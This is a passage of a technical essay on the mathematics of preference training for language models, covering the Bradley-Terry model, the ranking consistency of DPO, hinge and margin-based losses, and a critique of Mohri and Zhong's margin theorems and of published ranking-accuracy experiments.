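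Otherwise they can matter a lot. In the cycle above, suppose that annotators rarely compare C with A. The other two pairs then determine the fit, which puts A 0.41 above B and B 0.41 above C. It predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although annotators choose C 60% of the time. Neglecting a different pair could put B or C on top instead.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the preferences in a dataset follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly if the winning response comes from one source, the losing response comes from another, and the two are drawn independently given the prompt. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Developers produce data of this kind when they pair answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one. An answer that the strong model gives with probability 0.03 and the weak one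 with probability 0.01 gets a score of 1.1. A high score doesn't guarantee quality, because a phrase also scores highly if the strong model simply uses it more often than the weak one does.

When both responses in a pair come independently from the same source μ, one can say exactly which order the fit produces. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

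Σ μ(y′)·σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = Σ μ(y′)·p(y ≻ y′) for every response y.

The right-hand side is how often y beats a random opponent, which social choice theory, the study of voting rules, calls the normalised Borda score. The left-hand side is an increasing function of s(y), the same one for every response, so the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) state this result for DPO's relative score in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adapting earlier work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell on reward models. IPO ranks responses the same way by design.

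This explains the last row of the table. A wins 55.5% of the time on average against the other two responses, and B wins 69.5%. B loses narrowly to A but beats C far more often than A does, so the fit gives B a higher reward than A. This can't happen if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because a response with a higher reward then has a higher win rate against every opponent.

### Losses that classify correctly and rank wrongly

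The results so far are for the logistic loss. The hinge loss can fail to give the right order even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gao and Zhou (2012) found this in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, in a slightly different setting where each item has some probability of being positive and the aim is to score positive items above negative ones. Their main theorem is that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a pairwise loss to rank correctly. The hinge loss is calibrated, but in their counterexample with three items, minimising it gives two items the same score even though one is more likely to be positive.

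The same thing happens with preference pairs. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.55, and A beats C with probability 0.647. These probabilities satisfy the Bradley-Terry model. With a margin of 1 and equally frequent comparisons, the average hinge loss is as follows.

| Scores of A, B, C | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.835 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.852 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.920 |

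The first row is the minimum, and it ties B with C. For any one pair, the hinge loss is lowest when the gap equals the margin of 1, however narrow the majority. But three pairs can't all have a gap of 1, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The minimum therefore sets the gap to zero for B and C, the pair with the weakest majority. The test for classification misses this problem because minimising the loss on each pair alone gives the right order.

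The logistic loss avoids this because the score gap that minimises it on each pair is the log-odds, and under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of A over C equal the sum of those of A over B and B over C. Gao and Zhou show that the exponential loss has the same property. They also prove that, in their setting, any convex, differentiable, non-increasing loss with a negative slope at zero ranks correctly. This covers the squared hinge, and even a hinge whose corner has been slightly rounded. The plain hinge, they show, is safe when labels contain no noise. SLiC-HF is therefore exposed to this failure only to the extent that annotators disagree, but they usually do disagree.

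An earlier and more general result covers every convex loss, the logistic included. In 2010, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan showed in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* that many common surrogates are inconsistent for ranking, even when there is little noise in the preferences. By "low noise" they mean that the preferences reinforce each other. If A leads B by some net number of votes and B leads C by another, then A must lead C by at least the sum of the two. The counterexample in the slides for their talk, *Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), has three items, and one can put numbers to it:

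| Comparison | Votes for first | Votes for second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 | 0 |
| B against C | 40 | 0 |
| A against C | 550 | 450 |

A leads B by 10 votes, B leads C by 40, and A leads C by 100, so the right order is A, B, C. The logistic fit gives scores of 0.23 for A, 1.44 for B and 0 for C, which puts B well above A even though all ten annotators who compared them chose A.

The thousand comparisons between A and C keep their scores close together. B's score then depends on 40 votes that raise it and 10 that lower it. If B were level with A, the upward force would be 40 × σ(−0.23) = 17.7 and the downward force 10 × σ(0) = 5, so B's score keeps rising until the two forces balance at 1.44. The 450 votes for C over A cancel most of the 550 for A over C, so A ends up barely above C despite having the largest net lead in the table.

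This example depends on the uneven counts. If annotators compare each pair of the three responses equally often, the low-noise condition guarantees that A has a higher average win probability than B, and B than C, so the logistic fit gets the order right. Preference datasets rarely have even counts, because most possible pairs of responses never appear in them.

In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) extend the result to all convex losses of this form and to losses that add a margin for each pair. They also note that minimising the ranking error itself is NP-hard when preferences are arbitrary, so a surrogate that is easy to minimise can't rank correctly in every case unless P = NP.

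Their remedy is to subtract the minority's votes from the majority's for each pair, then apply the loss only to the net lead. In the example, this leaves 10 votes for A over B, 40 for B over C and 100 for A over C. Any convex, non-increasing loss with a negative slope at zero then gives the right order, provided the majority preferences contain no cycle. This is practical for a search engine, where many users choose among the same results. Most preference datasets hold only one label per pair, so there are no opposing votes to subtract.

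### Annotators who want different things

Even if every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, their pooled preferences may not, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size judge summaries.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
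| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat short ones and long ones 50.3% of the time. The first and third groups each choose medium over short with probability 0.73, and the second almost never does, so medium wins just over half of these comparisons overall. DPO ranks medium first, which is correct as a ranking of pairs because it agrees with the majority on every pair. The labels record which summary won, and a strong preference can add only a little to a win probability that is already close to 1.

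In a second example from the same paper, two equally large groups rate three responses. One group gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. With these rewards fixed, DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first above the second when the third makes up 4%.

How much can this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by distortion, the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))). (They write β for k, which has nothing to do with DPO's β.) A larger k means more decisive users. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee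 a distortion below

(k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.5 at k = 5.

Different populations can produce identical votes. Suppose 11% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the other 89% give A 0 and every other response 0.05. At k = 5, the minority's near-certain votes for A balance the majority's slight preference against it, so every response wins half its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.11, while each alternative's is 0.04. Because the votes don't distinguish A from the alternatives, a training method can identify A as the best response only by luck.

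DPO does worse than this minimum. In the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse, DPO and the two-stage route produce the same policy, which always picks the response with the highest Borda score when there is no limit on distance from the reference. Its distortion then grows at least in proportion to k, at about twice the rate of the minimum, and at most as k². When the policy has to stay near a reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. In their construction, annotators mostly compare A and B with a third response, C, and rarely with each other. The fitted scores are accurate for comparisons with C but wrong about A and B. The reference model almost never produces C, so the policy has to choose between A and B using those wrong scores.

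This construction needs a dataset whose responses are very different from the reference model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad DPO can be when the pairs come from the reference model itself, and their bounds describe worst cases rather than typical populations. They prove that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum in every setting they consider. It searches for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy within the same distance of the reference, so it uses the pairwise win rates directly instead of assigning scores.

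### A policy class that is too narrow

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study a similar-looking failure with a different cause. Their annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so triangle-curl is zero and suitable scores exist, but the policy can't express them. DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, again weighting each pair by how often annotators compare it.

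Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference is uniform. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability lowers B's. If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, A wins 73% of them, and DPO fits this by setting θ = 1/β. At β = 10, the probabilities become 37% for A, 30% for B and 33% for C. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.97.

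Given the true reward, the two-stage route can't lower the average reward in this way, because it can always stay at the reference policy, which incurs no KL penalty. DPO and the two-stage route are equivalent when the policy can represent the optimum, but here they give different results even though the preferences are ideal. Comparing all three pairs equally often would help only in part, because DPO would then make θ negative and rank B first, but put A below C.

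Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted rewards can include ones the policy can't express. In their experiments with language models, it consistently matched held-out preferences better than DPO. A larger model can also fix this kind of failure, though not triangle-curl. If the policy could set the three probabilities independently, DPO would recover the order B, A, C from the same lopsided data, as long as some comparisons involved B.

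## Limited models and the case for an explicit margin

Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy failed because it couldn't express the right order. Mohri and Zhong study models that can rank any given pair correctly, but for some pairs no setting of the weights separates the two responses by more than a tiny amount. Ranking such a pair correctly lowers the loss only slightly, so a model can get close to the lowest loss it can achieve and still have the pair in the wrong order. Mohri and Zhong conclude that preference losses need an explicit margin. Their theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it shows less about DPO than they claim.

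### Consistency within a class of models

Let H be the set of scoring functions that a model can represent, for instance one network architecture with every permitted setting of its weights. For a function h in H, write R(h) for its pairwise ranking error and R_Φ(h) for its average surrogate loss, and write R*(H) and R_Φ*(H) for the lowest values that any function in H reaches. An H-consistency bound is a guarantee of the form

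R(h) − R*(H) ≤ Γ(R_Φ(h) − R_Φ*(H)),

which has to hold for every h in H and every distribution of pairs and labels. Γ is a non-decreasing function that is zero at zero, so a model whose loss approaches the best in its class must also approach the best ranking error in its class. Wills and colleagues, by contrast, compare a predictor with the best of all predictors, whether or not any network could represent it.

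The full bound adds a correction, the minimisability gap, to each side. This is the difference between the loss of the best single function and the average loss from picking the best function for each pair separately. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) describes it as a quantity that training cannot reduce. In ordinary classification, the gap disappears once H contains every function. Mohri and Zhong apply this to ranking, where it isn't generally true, because even unrestricted scores can't fit preferences that depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

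### A pair that no model can separate

Mohri and Zhong's negative result (Theorem 4.3) makes three assumptions about H. First, for any pair of responses, some function in H ranks the pair correctly, whichever response won. Second, H contains the zero function, which gives every response the same score. Third, for any ε > 0, there is a prompt with two responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. They call this third property equicontinuity and have in mind responses that are near-synonyms.

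To prove the theorem, choose a small ε, take the pair that the third assumption supplies, and let the whole dataset consist of that pair, always with the same winner. Some function in H ranks the pair correctly, so the best ranking error is 0. No function can push u above ε, so no loss is lower than Φ(ε). The zero function has a loss of Φ(0), and it ties the two responses, which Mohri and Zhong's tie rule counts as an error for the label they choose. A valid bound would therefore need

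1 ≤ Γ(Φ(0) − Φ(ε)).

With the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is Γ(0.6931 − 0.6882), or about Γ(0.005). A smaller ε brings the argument arbitrarily close to zero. So Γ must be at least 1 everywhere, and the bound only limits the ranking error to 100%.

The proof adapts one by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), who proved the same result in *Ranking with Abstention* for linear models and one-layer neural networks with bounded weights. In a related setting where a tie counts as half an error, they get a floor of 1/2 instead of 1.

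The theorem doesn't depend on the tie rule. By the first assumption, H also contains a function that strictly misranks the pair, by a margin that must be less than ε. This function has a ranking error of 1 under any tie rule, but its loss exceeds the best in the class by at most Φ(−ε) − Φ(ε), which equals ε for the logistic loss.

### What the theorem rules out

In the proof, the dataset that defeats Γ is chosen after Γ is proposed, so the theorem shows that no single guarantee can cover every dataset. It doesn't identify a dataset on which DPO fails or show that any particular training run has gone wrong.

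Such a failure would show in the loss, which stays near 0.69 on the bad pair, the value for an untrained policy. Mohri and Zhong state in their abstract that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, and the lay summary of their ICML 2026 paper likewise describes a model that seems to do perfectly on the surrogate while ranking wrongly. For DPO this is false if "perfectly" means a loss of zero. The logistic loss is at least log 2 on every misordered pair, so an average loss of 0.01 means that at most 1.4% of pairs are in the wrong order. However, a loss close to the best in the model class can be misleading when that best is itself poor.

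This also explains why the theorem doesn't conflict with Wills and colleagues' positive result. On the bad pair, the best unrestricted predictor has a loss of zero, so the zero function is 0.69 above the minimum by Wills and colleagues' measure and 0.005 above it by Mohri and Zhong's. An excess of 0.69 is too large for the square-root bound to be informative. The bound applies to neural networks, since it holds for any function, but it becomes informative only when the network's loss is close to what an unrestricted predictor could achieve.

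More basically, language models may not satisfy the assumptions. Mohri and Zhong say that they do because they compute continuous functions, but a family of continuous functions need not be equicontinuous, and responses are strings of tokens, which don't vary continuously. A model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible pairs. If, for each pair, some setting of the weights separates it, then each pair's largest possible separation is positive. Because there are finitely many pairs, the smallest of these values is positive too. For any ε below it, the pair that the proof needs doesn't exist. But that smallest value could be so tiny that a guarantee depending on it would be nearly useless.

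If the weights can grow without limit, the theorem fails more plainly. A class of models that allows all scores to be multiplied by any positive number can separate by any amount every pair it can separate at all, so it can't contain a pair that every function leaves nearly tied. Mohri and Zhong rely on this scaling when they argue that large language models, whose logits have no upper limit, can satisfy any fixed margin. Mao and colleagues' version avoids the problem by bounding the weights explicitly, and the worry is best read as applying to bounded models. Weight decay, low-rank training and short runs all restrict which models training can reach.

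Mohri and Zhong themselves restore consistency in Theorem 5.5, which assumes finitely many pairs, labels that never contradict each other, and a model that can order all the pairs correctly and scale up its logits. As the logits grow, every signed score difference goes to infinity, the loss goes to zero and no ranking errors remain. The proof gives each whole response one logit, whereas a language model has logits for each token. With 1,000 equally weighted pairs, a single misordered pair adds more than 0.00069 to the average logistic loss, so an average below that rules out any misordered pairs. Most preference datasets are finite and hold one label per pair, so the theorem covers the training data in many real cases, but it gives no guarantee for new pairs.

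Mao and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the missing guarantee needn't matter much in practice. They trained a 34-layer image network with the exponential loss to rank photographs by class number, and it misordered 8.33% of the test pairs. Their remedy lets the ranker abstain, for a fixed penalty, on pairs whose inputs are closer together than some threshold. With the best threshold and a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, the total loss fell to 8.25%, a drop within the variation between runs. With penalties of 0.3 and 0.5, no threshold helped.

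### Separating every pair by a fixed amount

The first repair in Mohri and Zhong's paper removes close calls from the class. Suppose every function in H separates every two responses by at least γ, and for each pair H contains functions that separate it by exactly γ in either direction. For a convex, non-increasing loss, apart from the minimisability gaps, this gives

R(h) − R*(H) ≤ [R_Φ(h) − R_Φ*(H)] / [Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ)].

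The proof works pair by pair. If a share η of annotators, more than half, prefers the first response, a function that ranks the pair wrongly must place it at −γ or below. Its average loss is at least ηΦ(−γ) + (1 − η)Φ(γ). A function that places the pair at +γ has an average loss of ηΦ(γ) + (1 − η)Φ(−γ). The difference is (2η − 1)·[Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ)], where 2η − 1 is the ranking accuracy lost by getting the pair wrong.

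For DPO, with γ measured on δ − δ_ref before multiplying by β, the denominator log(1 + e^(βγ)) − log(1 + e^(−βγ)) simplifies to βγ, so the coefficient is 1/(βγ). At β = 0.1 and γ = 10, an excess loss of 0.01 lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. At γ = 1, the bound rises to ten points for the same excess loss.

No language model belongs to a class in which the scores of every two responses differ by at least 1, because the scores of the 10¹⁸⁸ possible responses of 40 tokens would have to span a range of about 10¹⁸⁸. Mohri and Zhong give a different reason. If a score difference varies continuously with the prompt, it can't change sign without passing through zero, which the margin forbids, so the model could never prefer one response for some prompts and the other for the rest. They treat the hard margin as too restrictive for practice and move the margin into the loss.

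### Shifting the loss

The shifted loss is Φ(u − γ). Applied to DPO's score it raises every pair's margin by the same amount, and applied to a per-token score it is SimPO. A pair in the wrong order has u ≤ 0, so its shifted loss is at least Φ(−γ), and therefore

R(h) ≤ (average shifted loss) / Φ(−γ).

Theorem 6.2 restates this inequality in terms of excess losses, which adds a term called the margin approximation gap. This gap measures how far the class falls short of meeting the margin. Mohri and Zhong interpret the theorem as proof that a margin is necessary for consistency.

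It can't prove that, because an upper bound that holds with a margin shows nothing about what happens without one. The inequality also holds at γ = 0, where it becomes the familiar bound of loss divided by log 2. The shift doesn't fix the bad pair either, because Φ(u − γ) is itself a continuous, non-increasing function of u, so Theorem 4.3 still applies. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 2, the zero function's shifted loss is 2.127 and the best possible is 2.118. After division by Φ(−2), the excess contributes 0.004 to the bound and the approximation gap contributes 0.996, so the bound is again 100%. Shifted losses can have a guarantee despite the negative theorem only because that guarantee includes the approximation gap, which can be large.

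A moderate margin can still tighten the bound when a model has separation to spare. Suppose a model can separate pairs by up to K = 10, with β = 1 and an excess loss of 0.01. Mohri and Zhong's formula for the best margin,

γ* ≈ K + (1/β)·log(ε/(βK)), where ε is now the excess loss,

gives about 3.1. The guaranteed ranking error is then 0.35%, compared with 1.4% without a margin. This calculation holds the excess loss fixed as the margin changes, which training may not do.

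The effect of a shift depends on the loss. With the exponential loss, subtracting γ from u multiplies every pair's loss by e^γ, so the margin cancels out of the bound and only rescales the training objective. Mohri and Zhong credit IPO's robustness to a built-in margin, but Theorem 6.2 assumes a non-increasing loss, and IPO's parabola rises beyond its target. The inequality still holds for IPO because it uses only the shape of the loss at u ≤ 0, where the parabola falls. But the argument about scaling up the logits fails, because IPO's loss goes to infinity as every score difference grows.

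### A margin that depends on meaning

A uniform margin asks for the same separation between two paraphrases as between a right answer and a wrong one. Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware DPO, or SA-DPO, whose margin grows with the distance between the responses:

−log σ(β(δ − δ_ref) − τ·d(y_w, y_l)).

In the main SA-DPO experiments, d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent meaning. Other suggested choices are edit distance for code and the gap between the two responses' rewards under a teacher model. With β = 1 and τ ≈ 3.4, the added margin averages 0.7. The reference gap stays in the loss, so a pair with δ_ref = −10 and an average distance needs a gap of −9.3 instead of −10. SA-DPO therefore requires a slightly larger improvement over the reference, but usually does not require the probabilities to be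 in the correct order.

Mohri and Zhong's description of SA-DPO as relaxing the margin for similar responses is true relative to SimPO but not to DPO, which adds no margin to relax. SA-DPO adds a margin that is never negative, and its loss for near-identical responses is almost the same as DPO's.

The theorem behind the method applies to a different loss, which divides each pair's shifted loss by Φ(−τd). SA-DPO as trained leaves out this division. With the logistic loss, the division would multiply the loss by 1.44 for identical responses but by only 0.47 for a pair with a margin of 2, so it would emphasise paraphrases. Mohri and Zhong also argue that a uniform bound breaks down when some responses are very similar, because 1/Φ(−γ) grows without bound as γ shrinks. For the logistic loss, however, 1/Φ(−γ) rises only to 1.44. The hard margin's coefficient, 1/(βγ), does grow without bound.

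### Ranking losses by their tails

A model with bounded scores may be unable to meet the margin. If K is the largest score difference it can produce, the best it can do on an undisputed pair is a shifted loss of Φ(K − γ). Mohri and Zhong compare losses by the ratio

Φ(K − γ) / Φ(−γ),

which they call the margin-capacity profile. It is the bound on the ranking error of a model that orders every pair correctly, as widely as it can. Its true error is zero, so a smaller ratio means a less wasteful bound.

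The first three columns of ratios below assume K = 1 and unanimous labels. The last column assumes that 27% of annotators dissent on every pair and that the model's score difference is the value, up to 1, that minimises its average loss.

| Loss | γ = 0 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 | γ = 2, 27% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Logistic | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
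| Cubic hinge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

At a margin of 2, the losses follow the order Mohri and Zhong describe, in which losses that grow faster for badly misordered pairs have smaller ratios. They rank IPO equal to the squared hinge. For a hinge raised to the power k, the ratio is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k, so a tenth power would reduce it to 0.02.

They also say that the ratio decays to zero as the margin grows for these heavy-tailed losses and tends to 1 for bounded losses, but their formula gives 1 in both cases. Raising the margin beyond what the model can reach worsens the bound for every loss in the table, and at K = 1 the best choice for each is no margin.

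The result of the comparison also depends on the labels being unanimous. When 27% of the labels dissent, no model can have a ranking error below 27%, and the cubic hinge loses nearly all its advantage over the logistic loss because it penalises the dissenting labels so heavily. The squared hinge does best, but only by a few points.

### What the experiments measured

Mohri and Zhong tested the tail argument with a margin of 1 on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and kept its rank at 8 to limit the model. After 550 steps, averaged over five runs, accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge.

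A model could match 99.7% of fresh labels only if annotators almost never disagreed, so these figures probably show how well each loss fits its training pairs. Fitting every label may not be desirable when some of them are mistakes. Part of the difference may also come from how quickly each method trains. At a tie with a margin of 1, the gradient weight is 0.73 for the logistic loss, 4 for the squared hinge and 12 for the cubic hinge, and all three methods trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. Mohri and Zhong attribute the cubic hinge's fast progress to its larger gradients. A longer DPO run would show how much of the gap is permanent.

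A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses. The test pairs were split by the semantic distance between the two responses in each pair.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distant half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Closer half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Closest fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

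The differences in the first two rows are small but several times the variation between runs. The last row has the largest gain, and SA-DPO's lead over DPO on similar responses comes entirely from these most similar pairs, whichever way "fifth" is read. If it means the closest fifth of all pairs, and these lie inside the closer half, they make up two fifths of that half, and accuracy on the remaining three fifths works out at 80.0% for DPO and 75.7% for SA-DPO. If it means a fifth of the closer half alone, the figures are 74.8% and 74.3%. SA-DPO's loss differs least from DPO's on the most similar pairs, so a relaxed margin could explain its lead over SimPO there, but not its lead of 11 points over DPO.

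With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a different dataset of 7,000 pairs, accuracy on the distant and close halves was 77.4% and 72.7% for DPO, 78.7% and 73.3% for SimPO, and 79.8% and 74.6% for SA-DPO. Mohri and Zhong also tested these models on 200 conversational prompts. PairRM, a model trained to compare answers, rated SA-DPO's answer above DPO's 58.5% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 65%, so SA-DPO was probably better, but by an uncertain amount. The paper's appendix attributes the prompts to MT-Bench, but *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* reports that MT-Bench has only 80, so some must have come from elsewhere.

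The synonym test gave the strangest result. Mohri and Zhong built 100 pairs of responses with nearly the same wording and trained Llama-3-8B on them with each method. They expected DPO to create differences between equivalent answers and SA-DPO not to.

| Method | Final loss | Final score difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1695 | 1.70 |
| SA-DPO | 0.003 | 6.32 |

SA-DPO was meant to relax the margin but ended with the larger separation. The direction is expected, since SA-DPO adds a small positive margin and DPO adds none, but the size is harder to explain. A loss of 0.003 at a score difference of 6.32 implies an added margin of about 0.5. If the score difference u grew at a rate equal to its gradient weight, DPO would take about 6.2 units of time to reach 1.70, and SA-DPO with a margin of 0.5 would reach about 2.05 in the same time. No margin would let it reach 6.32 in that time, because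 the logistic weight never exceeds 1. The optimiser, the number of steps or the scale of the scores probably contributed more than the margin did.

Mohri and Zhong count SA-DPO's low loss as a success and describe DPO as stalled. But if the two responses are equivalent, annotators should split evenly, and the correct score difference is zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. By that standard both methods memorised arbitrary labels, SA-DPO more thoroughly. Responses with similar wording can also differ greatly in meaning. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word, and a model should separate them widely.

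### Other adaptive margins

Several other methods from 2025 also vary the margin from pair to pair, but they differ in which pairs get a larger one. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, give a large margin to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order and none to pairs it ranks correctly. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, trains a reward model first and then reweights the DPO loss so that small reward differences count for more and large ones for less. If the multiplier is 4, a reward difference of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference, is treated as a difference of 2, or 88%. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* instead lowers the margin on pairs with a small score difference, on the grounds that their labels are unreliable, and shows that this resembles label smoothing, which trains on softened labels. Both approaches improved results; Rho's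 method beat DPO on summaries of Reddit posts by 31 to 35 points (wins minus losses), and dynamic target margins improved on other methods by 4.4% on average across its benchmarks. A close pair should get more weight if the difference is subtle and less if the label is noise, but neither a reward model nor an embedding distance is enough to determine which applies.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) get this information by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. The weaker pair's current score difference then serves as the margin for the stronger pair. They also ran the plainest test of whether a margin is necessary, adding a fixed margin of 1 to DPO with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. Test accuracy changed from 71.15% to 71.18%, well within the variation between runs, although the resulting answers won 54.9%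 of comparisons scored by a reward model.

Chittepu and colleagues tested two versions of their adaptive margins. The first compares every pair with the same number of weaker ones, which gives weak preferences more influence. It reached 80.0% accuracy and a 57.8% win rate against DPO. The second compares pairs at random and reached only 71.1% accuracy but a 62.4% win rate. When they replaced the strength judgements with random ones, the first version's accuracy rose slightly, so its gain probably came from how often each pair appeared in training rather than from the margins.

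## Whether trained models rank the pairs correctly

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how often open language models give the preferred response the higher probability. They took 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets and scored the responses with more than a dozen models. Four of these were preference-trained: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO. On most of the datasets, all four ranked fewer than 60% of the pairs correctly (chance is 50%).

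### Open models in 2024

Zephyr is a good example of the pattern because its developers published versions of the model from before and after DPO. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, is a useful comparison.

| Dataset | Score | GPT-2 | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | whole response | 46.0% | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| | per token | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
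| Stanford Human Preferences | whole response | 23.9% | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| | per token | 40.6% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Alpaca Farm | whole response | 40.2% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| | per token | 50.2% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | whole response | 65.9% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| | per token | 81.5% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

Crowdworkers labelled the HH-RLHF pairs, the Stanford labels come from Reddit votes, and four annotators labelled each Alpaca Farm pair. The last dataset is synthetic and is the exception to the 60% rule.

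DPO changed Zephyr's figures by at most 1.4 points, less than the standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,000 pairs. Tulu 2's figures hardly changed either.

Accuracy based on whole-response scores is a poor measure of a model's quality. On the three datasets with human labels, GPT-2 comes within two points of Zephyr. Response length probably explains this, since any model tends to give a longer response a lower total probability, and the longer response is usually the preferred one. On the Stanford pairs, reversing any model's ranking would give an accuracy of about 76%. Scoring per token removes most of the length effect, but Zephyr's accuracy is still between 42% and 54% on the three human-labelled datasets, so length isn't the whole explanation.

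Another caveat is that many developers don't document their training data, so Chen and colleagues couldn't tell which datasets, if any, resembled what a model had trained on. A model that disagrees with Reddit voters may still have learned other people's preferences well.

The UltraFeedback results need separate treatment because each prompt has four responses, and a model was counted as correct only if it put all four in the right order. Random guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time (1 in 24), and the best model scored 3.5%. These numbers can't be compared with later pairwise accuracies on the same dataset.

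### What perfect training would achieve

Even a perfectly trained policy may rank some pairs incorrectly, since the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. Chen and colleagues calculate how many. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference equals the log-odds of the annotators' preference, so the optimal gap is

δ* = δ_ref + (1/β)·log(η/(1 − η)),

where η is the share of annotators who prefer y_w. The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with δ* above zero.

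The calculation needs several votes per pair, so it was run on Alpaca Farm. β was not known for every model, so five values from 0.01 to 10 were tried. For Zephyr 7B DPO, the median idealised accuracy was 99% and the observed accuracy was 42%. With per-token scores, the median idealised accuracy was 98% and the observed accuracy was 54%. Across the four models, observed accuracy was 19 to 59 points below the median idealised accuracy.

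With four annotators and ties left out, a vote can only be 3–1 or 4–0. A unanimous vote would make the log-odds infinite, so Chen and colleagues put the minority's share at 0.001 instead of zero. Each vote then moves the optimal gap by a fixed amount:

| β | 3–1 vote | 4–0 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 691 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 69 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Agreement among four annotators is weak evidence that 99.9% of all annotators would favour a response. If 80% favour it, four of them will all agree on it 41% of the time. In that case, the calculation uses log-odds of 6.9 when the true value is 1.4, which makes the shift five times too large.

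The 99% figure has a more serious problem. The ideal can only fall as β rises, so the median over the five values is the result at β = 1, where no pair moves by more than 6.9. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly. To reach 99%, more than half of all pairs would need a reference gap between −6.9 and 0, with almost none below that. Even to reach the lowest ideal, 90% at β = 10, nearly half of all pairs would need a gap between −0.69 and 0, so the probabilities of the two whole responses would have to differ by less than a factor of two.

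Gaps between whole responses are normally much wider. If the Alpaca Farm gaps were normally distributed with the standard deviation of 46.7 that Yang and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only about 6% of pairs would lie between −6.9 and 0. The ideal accuracy at β = 1 would then be 42% for pairs with a 3–1 vote and 47% for unanimous ones, leaving almost no shortfall to explain. At β = 0.1 it would be 51% and 90%. The spread may well be smaller for Alpaca Farm responses, but only a spread smaller by an order of magnitude or more would give the published figures.

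The per-token ideal of 98% is too high for another reason. The shift in the table applies to the log-probability of a whole response. For two 40-token responses, a shift of 11 is 0.27 per token, but the calculation adds the full 11 to the per-token gap.

The observed accuracies don't depend on any of this, but it is doubtful that perfect optimisation of the same objective would have brought them close to 100%.

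### The loss at which a pair changes order

A pair changes order when δ passes zero. Setting δ = 0 in the DPO loss gives

log(1 + e^(βδ_ref)),

and the pair is in the right order exactly when its loss is at or below this value. At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.31 for δ_ref = −10 and 0.007 for δ_ref = −50. For a pair that starts at +10 it is 1.31, so the loss could nearly double from its initial 0.69 before the order was lost.

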